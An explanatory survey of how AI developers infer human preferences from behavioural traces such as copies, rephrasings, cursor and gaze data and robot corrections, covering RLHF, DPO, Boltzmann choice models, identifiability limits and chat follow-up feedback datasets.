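# Learning human preferences from behavioural traces: sources, methods and biases

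## What are behavioural traces, and why use them instead of asking people?

Developers of AI systems need to know what people want, and they usually find out by asking. They pay or invite people to rate answers, pick the better of two, or write a good answer themselves, and then use the results to train and test the system. These ratings, comparisons and written answers are called curated labels. People also leave evidence of what they want as they go about ordinary tasks, for example when they copy a sentence, retype a question, push a robot's arm aside, or put the mugs back on the same shelf. A behavioural trace is a record of what a person did, produced without anyone asking them for a judgement.

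Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to get a refund on a train ticket. The user reads about half of the five-paragraph answer, copies one line, and then asks the question again in different words. The operator's servers store both messages, the answer and the time of each. Code in the web page can also record the copying, the scrolling and the path of the cursor. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people judge language models, also logged keystrokes, backspaces, clicks and idle time. Nobody asked the user whether the answer was correct, whether the copied line solved part of the problem, or why they stopped reading halfway. The user may have copied the line because it was the only useful part, or to check it somewhere else. They may have asked again because the answer was bad or because their first question was vague.

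Sessions like this are common. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to find them in the logs of a large Chinese assistant. It flags a "skim" when the next message arrives in under 30 seconds and the delay in seconds is less than 0.15 times the length of the answer. It flags a rephrasing when the new message closely resembles the previous one, and a language model then checks each match. In 40,000 sessions, it found 4,773 rephrasings, 756 skims and 65 presses of the dislike button.

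### From labels to a trained model

The usual way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it starts with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts how much a person would like it. Something has to connect scores to choices, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, name the Bradley-Terry model as the common option:

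$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. If two answers have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is chosen 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

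Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Call the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight of the penalty $\lambda$ (most papers write $\beta$). For any given reward, the best model under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Solved for the reward, this gives $r = \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the two models' probabilities. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is

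$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Neither formula requires that anyone was asked to compare the two answers, so the pairs can come from traces. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer that drew a complaint as $y^-$ and a new answer from the model being trained as $y^+$. The pair has the same form as a human comparison, but no person has confirmed that the new answer is better.

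### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is something a person does to express a judgement, such as pressing thumbs-up or choosing between two answers. Implicit feedback is something a person does for another purpose, such as copying an answer or rephrasing a question, from which someone else infers a judgement.

Papers do not apply this distinction consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart-emoji reactions and calls these signals implicit, although a user has to press and hold a message and then pick the heart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists liking alongside copying and sharing. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) groups "like" with click, watch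 and skip, and reserves "explicit" for questionnaires. In all three, "implicit" seems to mean anything the operator collects without asking the user a question. Papers also disagree about typed reactions. *WildFeedback* (2024) says users "explicitly express" satisfaction when they write "thank you", while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts "Great job!" as implicit.

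Here, feedback is explicit if the user acts in order to give an opinion, and implicit if they act for another reason. Hearts, thumbs and typed verdicts such as "that is wrong" are explicit, while copying, rephrasing and lingering are implicit. Feedback can be explicit even if nobody asked for it, so a heart that a user gives unprompted is both explicit feedback and a behavioural trace.

Search engines and recommender systems faced a shortage of ratings long before chatbots did. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Oard and Kim (1998) observed that the effort of rating puts people off. They sorted the behaviour that might replace ratings into examination (opening, reading time, buying), retention (saving, printing, deleting) and reference (forwarding, citing, cutting and pasting). Copying a line from the refund answer is an example of reference. *Optimizing Search Engines using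 Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) reported that three retrieval methods of clearly different quality drew clicks at almost the same average rank (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04), because people click the most promising link in view, however poor the list. A click therefore doesn't prove that a page is relevant. But a user who clicks the first, third and seventh results has presumably passed over the second on the way down, so the third looked better than the second, and the seventh looked better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. Joachims trained a ranking method on these pairs, which have the same form as the comparisons in RLHF. *Query Chains*, by Radlinski and Joachims, also inferred preferences from how searchers reword a query, an early version of learning from the rephrased chat question.

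### The sources

The table groups the sources by whether the trace arises from using software, as a by-product of attention, or in the physical world.

| Family | Source | What is recorded | What it might show | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction logs | Follow-up messages | Text and time of the user's next message | The last answer missed something | A vague first question; a new need |
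| Interaction logs | Edits | A draft before and after the user changed it | How the user wanted it to read | House style; facts that arrived later |
| Interaction logs | Acceptances and copies | Which output the user kept, inserted or copied | The output was good enough to use | Haste; a plan to rewrite it; copying in order to check it |
| Incidental behaviour | Gaze | Where on the screen the eyes rest, and for how long | Interest in that passage | Difficult wording; page layout; tracker error |
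| Incidental behaviour | Mouse | Cursor path and scrolling | How far the user read | A long answer that forces scrolling; a resting hand |
| Incidental behaviour | Facial expression | Video of the face, or measurements taken from it | Pleasure, annoyance, confusion | Something off screen; a habitual frown |
| Physical traces | Corrections | Force and direction of a push on a robot's arm | The robot's path was wrong at that point | An accidental bump; only one joint within reach |
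| Physical traces | Movement | The path of a body, hand or vehicle | The goal, and what the person avoids on the way | Fatigue; habit; an obstacle the sensor missed |
| Physical traces | Arranged surroundings | The state in which someone leaves a room or desk | What the person took care to keep in order | Another person's doing; lack of time |

Most of the large datasets come from interaction logs, because these accumulate wherever a service runs. Recording gaze requires a camera and a calibration for each session, and recording physical traces requires sensors or a robot.

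### The case for traces

Users rarely rate what an AI system produces. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers through nine weeks with a coding assistant. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down roughly 200 times in about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a heart. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports generated by a research assistant run by the Allen Institute for AI. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a slightly higher rate for a public tool that reviews scientific papers, where users voted 1.5% of the comments up and 1.0% down. Those users have to decide which comments to act on, so voting may interrupt their work less.

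A figure of "1–3% of users" also circulates but deserves some caution. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *DRIFT*, which states it without data of its own. The figure also refers to people, whereas those above refer to messages, reports or comments, so they can't be compared directly.

Rating a response doesn't help users with the task in hand, and Nam and colleagues attribute the low rating rates to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. In the same Google logs, an automatic classifier found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Its label matched the human one 75% of the time on a hand-checked sample, so the extra data contains many errors. At the Allen Institute, clicks on links to papers were more common than thumbs ratings and better predicted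 whether a user would come back. Users come back for their own reasons, although coming back doesn't mean they were well served.

Labels also cost money. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers from 21 language models, at £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to nearly £16,000 in wages for 68,371 scored answers, or about 23 pence each. This is a modest price, but doctors or programmers would cost much more than crowdworkers, and a developer has to pay again whenever the questions change. By comparison, the Allen Institute's log recorded 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other interactions in seven months, from people who had come to do their own research.

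Labels may also fail to represent the people who use the product. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines express the priorities of whoever wrote the guidelines, while users have other goals. Kirk and colleagues point out that many label datasets rely on small or narrow groups, and that a few heavy contributors often supply most of the ratings. In one large volunteer dataset, 89% of the contributors who answered a survey were men, with a median age of 26. Traces come from actual users but leave out everyone who does not use the product, so they replace one skewed sample with another that may or may not be closer to the people the developer has in mind.

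### The case against

Behavioural traces are common for some activities and rare for others. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that people copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy a line from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it, so the lack of a copy doesn't show that the user disliked the answer. The hearts in Meta's data are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A developer who trained on either signal alone would learn little about, for example, how well the assistant explains a tax form.

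Privacy is a harder problem for traces than for labels, because people who fill in a rating form know what they are handing over, while people generally don't think of moving a mouse as handing over anything. Chang and colleagues recorded cursor and gaze about ten times a second, with consent and without keeping video, and they warn that results like theirs may encourage companies to record people without asking. Text logs are sensitive because people paste their work into them. Users of the Allen Institute's tool pasted in whole paragraphs of draft manuscripts. Haddad and colleagues released only logs from users who had opted in, and dropped the queries in which a language model detected personal information.

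Behavioural traces from every source can be ambiguous. Hong and colleagues note that a user who shares an answer may be recommending it or complaining about it. At Google, the sentiment classifier mistook pasted error messages for anger until a second step separated the developer's own words from the log. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small model on users' reactions, and the first step in its scoring instructions is to decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count. Even a plain reply can mislead. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), choosing chatbot messages by whether they would get a reply produced the most controversial messages of any signal tested, possibly because provocation gets people to answer.

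A signal's meaning also changes when the product around it changes. In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a linked page is treated as a sign of satisfaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers search engines that show an AI-written overview above the links. There, the same behaviour may mean that the overview didn't answer the question and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it did and made the user curious about something further. The log entry is the same in both cases, so to infer a preference from it, an analyst has to make assumptions about what the user wanted and what else they could have done.

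## How can an action be read as evidence of a preference?

An act shows what a person wants only if they could have done something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general method on that idea. It treats every human act as a choice among options and assumes that people tend to choose options that lead to better results. The options are often implicit, meaning that nobody laid them out for the person.

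To read an action as evidence of a preference, an analyst has to specify a choice set, which lists the options the person had, and a grounding function, which translates each option into something the system could do. The translation is needed because a reward function scores the system's behaviour, while a shove or a sentence is the person's behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act is evidence that they prefer the robot standing still to the robot carrying on.

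### The choice formula

Call the act $c$, the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, the grounding function $\psi$ and the reward $r$. The probability of the act is then

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The Boltzmann choice model expresses the probability that a person chooses an act as a fraction. The numerator grows exponentially with the reward of the behaviour that the act stands for, and the denominator sums the same quantity over everything the person could have done. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the best option almost every time. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

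The exponential form comes from assuming as little as possible about how people choose. Suppose an analyst knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann pattern is the most random of them, so it assumes the least beyond what the analyst knows. A larger shortfall gives a smaller $\beta$. This argument makes the formula a sensible default, but it is not evidence that people err in this way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that, oddly, a person following the formula exactly would need a perfect estimate of every option's value and would then have to choose at random in just the right proportions.

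The formula runs from rewards to acts, and Bayes' rule turns it round. Starting from a prior probability $P(r)$ for each candidate reward, the analyst updates on the act:

$$P(r \mid c, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C})\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', \mathcal{C})\,P(r')}$$

Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections differ only in what goes into $\mathcal{C}$ and $\psi$.

| Act | Choice set | What each option stands for |
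|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers or robot paths on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction (a push on a robot's arm) | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person had expected it to do |

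In a comparison, the denominator has two terms, and the person has seen both options. In a demonstration, it has a term for every possible path, usually far too many to add up, so practical methods sample or approximate the sum. Other methods break a demonstration into single steps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines several kinds of feedback under the same formula. It treats each step as a choice among the actions available then, and scores each action by the total reward it can lead to. The table's last row also applies to chat assistants. If people praise and punish relative to what they expected, a thumbs-down compares the answer with one the user only imagined.

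For incidental traces, the analyst has to assume both what the user could have done instead and what the action says about their preference. A user who copied one line of an answer about refunds could have copied another line, the whole answer, or nothing. The user might prefer answers that contain that line, or answers that consist only of that line. A model trained on the second reading would learn to write much shorter answers.

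### A worked update

Suppose an analyst has two hypotheses about a person and considers them equally likely. Either A is better than B for the person by one point of reward, or B is better than A by one point. The person then picks B.

With $\beta = 2$, someone who prefers B picks it with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and someone who prefers A picks B by mistake with probability 0.12. The updated probability that B is better is therefore

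$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the two likelihoods are 0.62 and 0.38, and the probability rises only to 0.62. Each further pick of B multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, so four picks by the less reliable person shift the odds as much as one pick by the more reliable one.

Suppose the person never saw A, so their choice set contained only B. They would have picked B under either hypothesis, so both likelihoods equal 1 and the probability stays at 0.50. The log entry is identical in all three cases. The evidence comes from the option the person passed over, which a log of actions rarely includes.

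An analyst may also be unsure whether the person saw A. If the chance that they did is one half and $\beta$ is 2, the probability that B is better is 0.63, almost the same as for the careless person who certainly saw both. More picks under the same conditions would not show very well whether the person was careless or had not seen A, but asking "did you see A?" would settle it.

### When the assumed options are wrong

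*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot programmed to assume that the shopper saw both would infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

One study used simulations to test how much harm results when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In each trial, a simulated person showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one set, while the robot's calculation assumed another. The study measured harm as regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that used the right set. It ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch. The median regret was zero for every kind, so a wrong choice set often did no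 harm. When both sets contained the best route, the mean was also close to zero.

Regret was higher when the best route was missing from the person's options. Mean regret was 0.23 when the robot's assumed set contained all of the person's options plus others. When each set held routes that the other lacked, mean regret was 2.06, and the worst trial reached 24.7. In such a trial, a person may have only two bad routes, both through lava, and take the slightly less bad one. If every other route in the assumed set is shorter and crosses less lava, the person seems to have deliberately chosen the longest route through the most lava, so the robot infers the opposite of the true reward.

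Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large assumed set, since this makes the reversal less likely. That advice doesn't help in the peanuts example, where the assumed set was already too large. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "finish". The robot's assumed set also contained a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one extra option caused a regret of 0.67. Software users are often in the shopper's position, because they may know only six of the forty commands in a menu.

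### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the reward

Even with the right choice set, several rewards fit the same behaviour, because $\beta$ and $r$ appear in the choice formula only as a product. A person with $\beta = 2$ who values B one point above A picks B 88% of the time, as does one with $\beta = 0.5$ who values B four points above A. The data therefore cannot distinguish a weak preference acted on carefully from a strong one acted on carelessly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the same holds for sequences of actions, where a person who acts more randomly than the analyst assumes looks exactly like one with a scaled-down reward.

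Choices alone don't determine the sign of $\beta$ either. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick what they value less. Since $(-\beta)(-r) = \beta r$, a person who wants B and usually succeeds makes the same choices as a person who wants A and usually fails. If the analyst in the worked example gave $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = -2$ equal probability, the probability that B is better would stay at 0.50 even after a thousand picks.

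Sequences of actions add another ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward from actions observed over time. Suppose a person can go straight to their destination or stop on the way. One reward function gives no points for the stop, while another gives 90 points for arriving there and takes away 100 for leaving one step later. If the person counts a reward one step later at 0.9 of its value, the stop is worth $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$ under the second function too, so both functions predict the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that, for a Boltzmann-type agent in a single environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to shifts of this kind, which move reward between earlier and later steps.

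Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to every option doesn't change their ranking. Observing people in different environments can remove some of the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects the economic and machine-learning work on the subject, describes a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in what each action leads to, the inferred reward also applies in new environments, even though its exact values remain unknown.

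Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that remains even when a person is observed in more settings. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$, and every pair with $p(R) = \pi$ fits it perfectly. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. An observer therefore can't rule out any reward without making assumptions about the planner. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a system does in response, there is a reward that fits the behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the maximum possible across all systems and rewards.

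A natural reply is that scientists face this situation all the time and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They found three empty explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply does $\pi$.
- The person wants, at each step, to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and does it.
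- The person wants to avoid exactly that, and always does the worst thing by their own lights.

Each of these explanations needs a description of the policy $\pi$ and a few more lines of code. Any explanation that fits also has to generate $\pi$, so none can be much shorter. A true account of a person would be longer, because it has to include facts about their errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such effect. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more lines, so the true account and the one with exactly opposite preferences are about equally simple.

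The results about short explanations are theorems that hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a strange language in which the true account has a one-letter name. The claim that the true account is much longer is a conjecture supported by examples.

Every method in this field fixes $\beta$ above zero, which rules out the possibility that users want the opposite of what they ask for. Nobody who reads chat logs takes that possibility seriously, but no data could have supplied the assumption that excludes it. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative. They conclude that people must share a set of them, since people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. In practice, the difficult cases are less extreme, such as telling whether a user who always takes the first suggestion likes it best or doesn't read the rest.

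### Assumptions about error, mixed evidence and questions

One way to improve these inferences is to model human error more accurately. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared reward inference under the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that always assumed Boltzmann choice. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves, some of which made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a large one. Under the Boltzmann model, the same walk implies that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

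This helps only if the analyst knows which bias is at work. A more modest step is to keep the Boltzmann model and vary $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets $\beta$ separately for each comparison of AI answers, based on how reliable the judgement is likely to be. This reduces the influence of doubtful judgements, but a judgement produced by a bias still shifts the estimated preference in the wrong direction.

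An analyst can also combine sources. If acts are independent of one another given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, and each source can have its own choice set, grounding function and $\beta$. The choice of $\beta$ can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a person clicks A three times in haste ($\beta = 0.5$) and picks B once after careful thought ($\beta = 2$). The careful choice adds 2 to the log-odds in favour of B and the clicks subtract 1.5, so B's probability is 0.62. If the analyst instead gives all four acts $\beta = 1$, the log-odds are $1 - 3 = -2$ and B's probability falls to 0.12. The independence assumption can also fail. A user who misreads an answer may press dislike, rephrase and leave, in which case all three acts in the log result from the same misunderstanding.

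Jeon and colleagues also use the formula to choose which kind of feedback to request. They calculate how much each kind would reduce uncertainty about the reward on average, and request the one that would reduce it most. In their simulations, demonstrations were the better request at the start, when little was known, and comparisons were better later, for fine distinctions. They add that people also make a choice when they decide which kind of feedback to volunteer. For example, somebody who switches the robot off could have nudged it instead, so the problem was presumably serious.

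Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to explicit questions, because an answer is an act that a perverse planner could produce. But with explicit questions, the analyst knows the choice set and needs a weaker assumption. The assumption that people mostly answer a clear question correctly is easier to accept than the assumption that they scroll past only what they dislike. The analyst can also ask a few questions about the assumptions instead of the reward. For example, Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot check its assumed choice set with the person when an act looks implausible.

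### How errors in the human model carry over

Every model of human choice is wrong somewhere, so the size of the resulting error matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) showed which mistakes the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best behaviour for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. It still gets the full ranking of behaviours right if $\beta$ is wrong, but not if any other part of the model is wrong. This result concerns one overall $\beta$, so it doesn't cover the mixture of hasty clicks and careful choices. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error at all. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values later rewards, or a wrong account of what each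 action leads to.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct reward, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all behaviours identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and unrelated rewards come out near 0.5. An error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5. The trip with a stop shows why. For someone who discounts at 0.9, the 90 points and the 100-point penalty one step later cancel out. For someone who discounts at 0.89, the stop adds one point, or a thousand if the amounts are 90,000 and 100,000. An analyst who assumes 0.9 can't tell these reward functions apart, yet they imply quite different choices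 for a person whose rate is 0.89.

They also found that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who is almost indifferent between A and B picks each about half the time, so a slight error in the measured frequency is enough to rank the less preferred option first. That mistake matters little when the two are so close in value, but they prove that ruling out very small rewards doesn't remove the problem.

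Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found that a small change to the human model can lead to a very large error in the reward, but their example requires a bias tailored to the exact actions in the dataset. Under a further condition, strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This condition means roughly that once a higher reward for chocolate has made a person less likely to take vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. They found a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

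Their experiments agreed with the proportional bound. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future, and the reward error grew with the gap between real and assumed behaviour. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play.

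The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan inferred a single number in each test, such as the pad's position, and assumed that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say that assumption is false in most real cases, and their own results allow any reward function. They acknowledge that their negative results may weaken if the analyst can restrict the possible reward functions in advance. So a small error in the human model is tolerable when a few well-chosen numbers describe what the person might want, but much less so when the reward could be almost anything. A neural reward model trained on millions of chats is closer to the second case, although single choices between two answers avoid part of the difficulty because they involve no discounting.

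Later results show when this inference works. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator who acts consistently on a slightly mistaken version of the goal. The learned reward then performs about as well in new settings as the demonstrator would. The guarantee excludes people who never err, because the frequency of small mistakes reveals how much better one option is than another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines people who are still finding out what works. If the analyst assumes only that they come to do nearly as well as possible over time, their behaviour need not reveal how they rank the inferior options, because they may hardly ever try them. In all these cases, the analyst cannot tell from the calculation alone when its assumptions fail. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few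 Regressions* (2025) notes, a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's own.

### False beliefs

People act on what they believe, and an analyst who overlooks a false belief will mistake its effect for a preference. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on an online forum, describes someone who takes the long way round because they don't know about a shortcut. An analyst who assumes they knew about it will conclude that something on the longer route attracted them. Missing data can lead to the same mistake. When a person fetches a key before opening a chest and the record doesn't show who holds the key, the person seems to value the corner where it lay for its own sake.

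Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can predict the same behaviour in one environment but disagree in another. For example, a person on a grid may believe that the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up-right or down-right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With corresponding values for the other directions, both functions predict the same behaviour from this person. On firm ground, a step to the right always goes straight right, so it earns 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second. A robot that learned from this person might therefore move in the wrong direction on firm ground.

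For false beliefs of this kind, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give an upper bound on the gap between real and assumed behaviour that is proportional to the error in the belief. But the constant of proportionality is large. With four actions, rewards of at most one point and a discount rate of 0.9, it is 800, so the bound permits very different behaviour even when the belief is off by a hundredth. In their simulations, the errors were much milder than the bound allows. They also cite Reddy and colleagues, who estimated people's goals together with their beliefs about how a system moves, and recovered the goals more accurately.

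False beliefs affect chat logs in the same way. Suppose the assistant says that train tickets are refundable for 30 days when the limit is 14, and the user copies that line. They wanted a correct rule and believed they had one. A reward model trained on that copy would score the false statement higher. If the user learned the real limit, they would no longer choose that answer, but they would still want a correct rule. Mistaken beliefs can also shape what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that students' preferences about their own education rested partly on inaccurate theories of learning and changed when researchers corrected those theories.

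## What can a model learn from what users type next?

Users' replies to an answer sometimes explain what was wrong with it. Clicks and copied text don't provide that information. Liu and colleagues sort these reactions into five types, using a scheme by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. A user may praise the answer, rephrase the request, point out an error, point out an error and explain how to fix it, or ask for something the answer left out. All except praise count as negative. Any other message, such as a new request, counts as no feedback.

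Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to write an email claiming a refund on a train ticket. The table lists what the user types after each answer.

| Next message | Likely label | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask the train company for my money back. The train was cancelled." | Rephrasing: the draft missed the point | The draft was fine, but the user had forgotten to mention the cancellation |
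| "Make it under 100 words." | Correction: the draft was too long | A new requirement that nobody could have guessed |
| "What are fare conditions?" | Clarification: the draft used a term without explaining it | Interest in a good answer |
| "Thanks for trying, I'll just ring them." | Praise | A polite way of giving up |
| "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" | New request, no feedback | The user got what they wanted, or gave up on it |

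Researchers disagree about messages like the third, so the same question could lower an answer's score under one scheme and raise it under another. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative, whereas *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a related follow-up question as a sign of engagement and therefore of a good answer.

### How often users react

Most of this research uses two public logs of real users' conversations. WildChat holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors try out and compare models. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and contain more odd or ill-defined tasks. Both groups of users may differ from those of an ordinary product.

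In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Excluding opening requests, about 55% were new requests, 36% were retries with some feedback, 7% were retries that added nothing, and under 2% were praise. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-ups from the same log and found 17% negative and 1% positive. The figures probably differ because Jin and colleagues define feedback more broadly, counting added detail as well.

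Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second turns in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth turn on, it appeared in 24 of 25 in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. These rates are high partly because the sample favours long conversations, and people who got what they wanted have less reason to keep writing. The LMSYS sample also consisted of conversations in which earlier annotators had found feedback.

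Finding these messages automatically is difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback the annotators had marked. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but less well on the exact type (0.60).

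### Turning replies into training pairs

*WildFeedback* builds preference pairs from real conversations. GPT-4 identifies typical signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in conversations that have thumbs ratings, then uses them to score other conversations. Where a user seems dissatisfied, it summarises what they wanted and writes a better answer, which is marked as preferred over the original. Models trained on these pairs matched user preferences better on standard benchmarks and on a test that gave the judge a checklist. However, a weaker model might improve just by imitating GPT-4, whatever the users had said.

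DRIFT, the method from Wang and colleagues, pairs a criticised answer with a fresh one written by the model being trained, so it doesn't need a stronger model. Training starts with 491 pairs in which a user was dissatisfied with one answer and satisfied with its revision. Then, in each round, the current model is given the conversation, including the complaint, and writes a new answer. Each round ends with one pass of DPO.

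After two rounds of training on about 11,000 turns in which users expressed dissatisfaction, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Much of that gain seems to come from longer answers, which such judges tend to favour. Corrected for length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, and training on the 491 starting pairs alone had already raised it to 42.1%.

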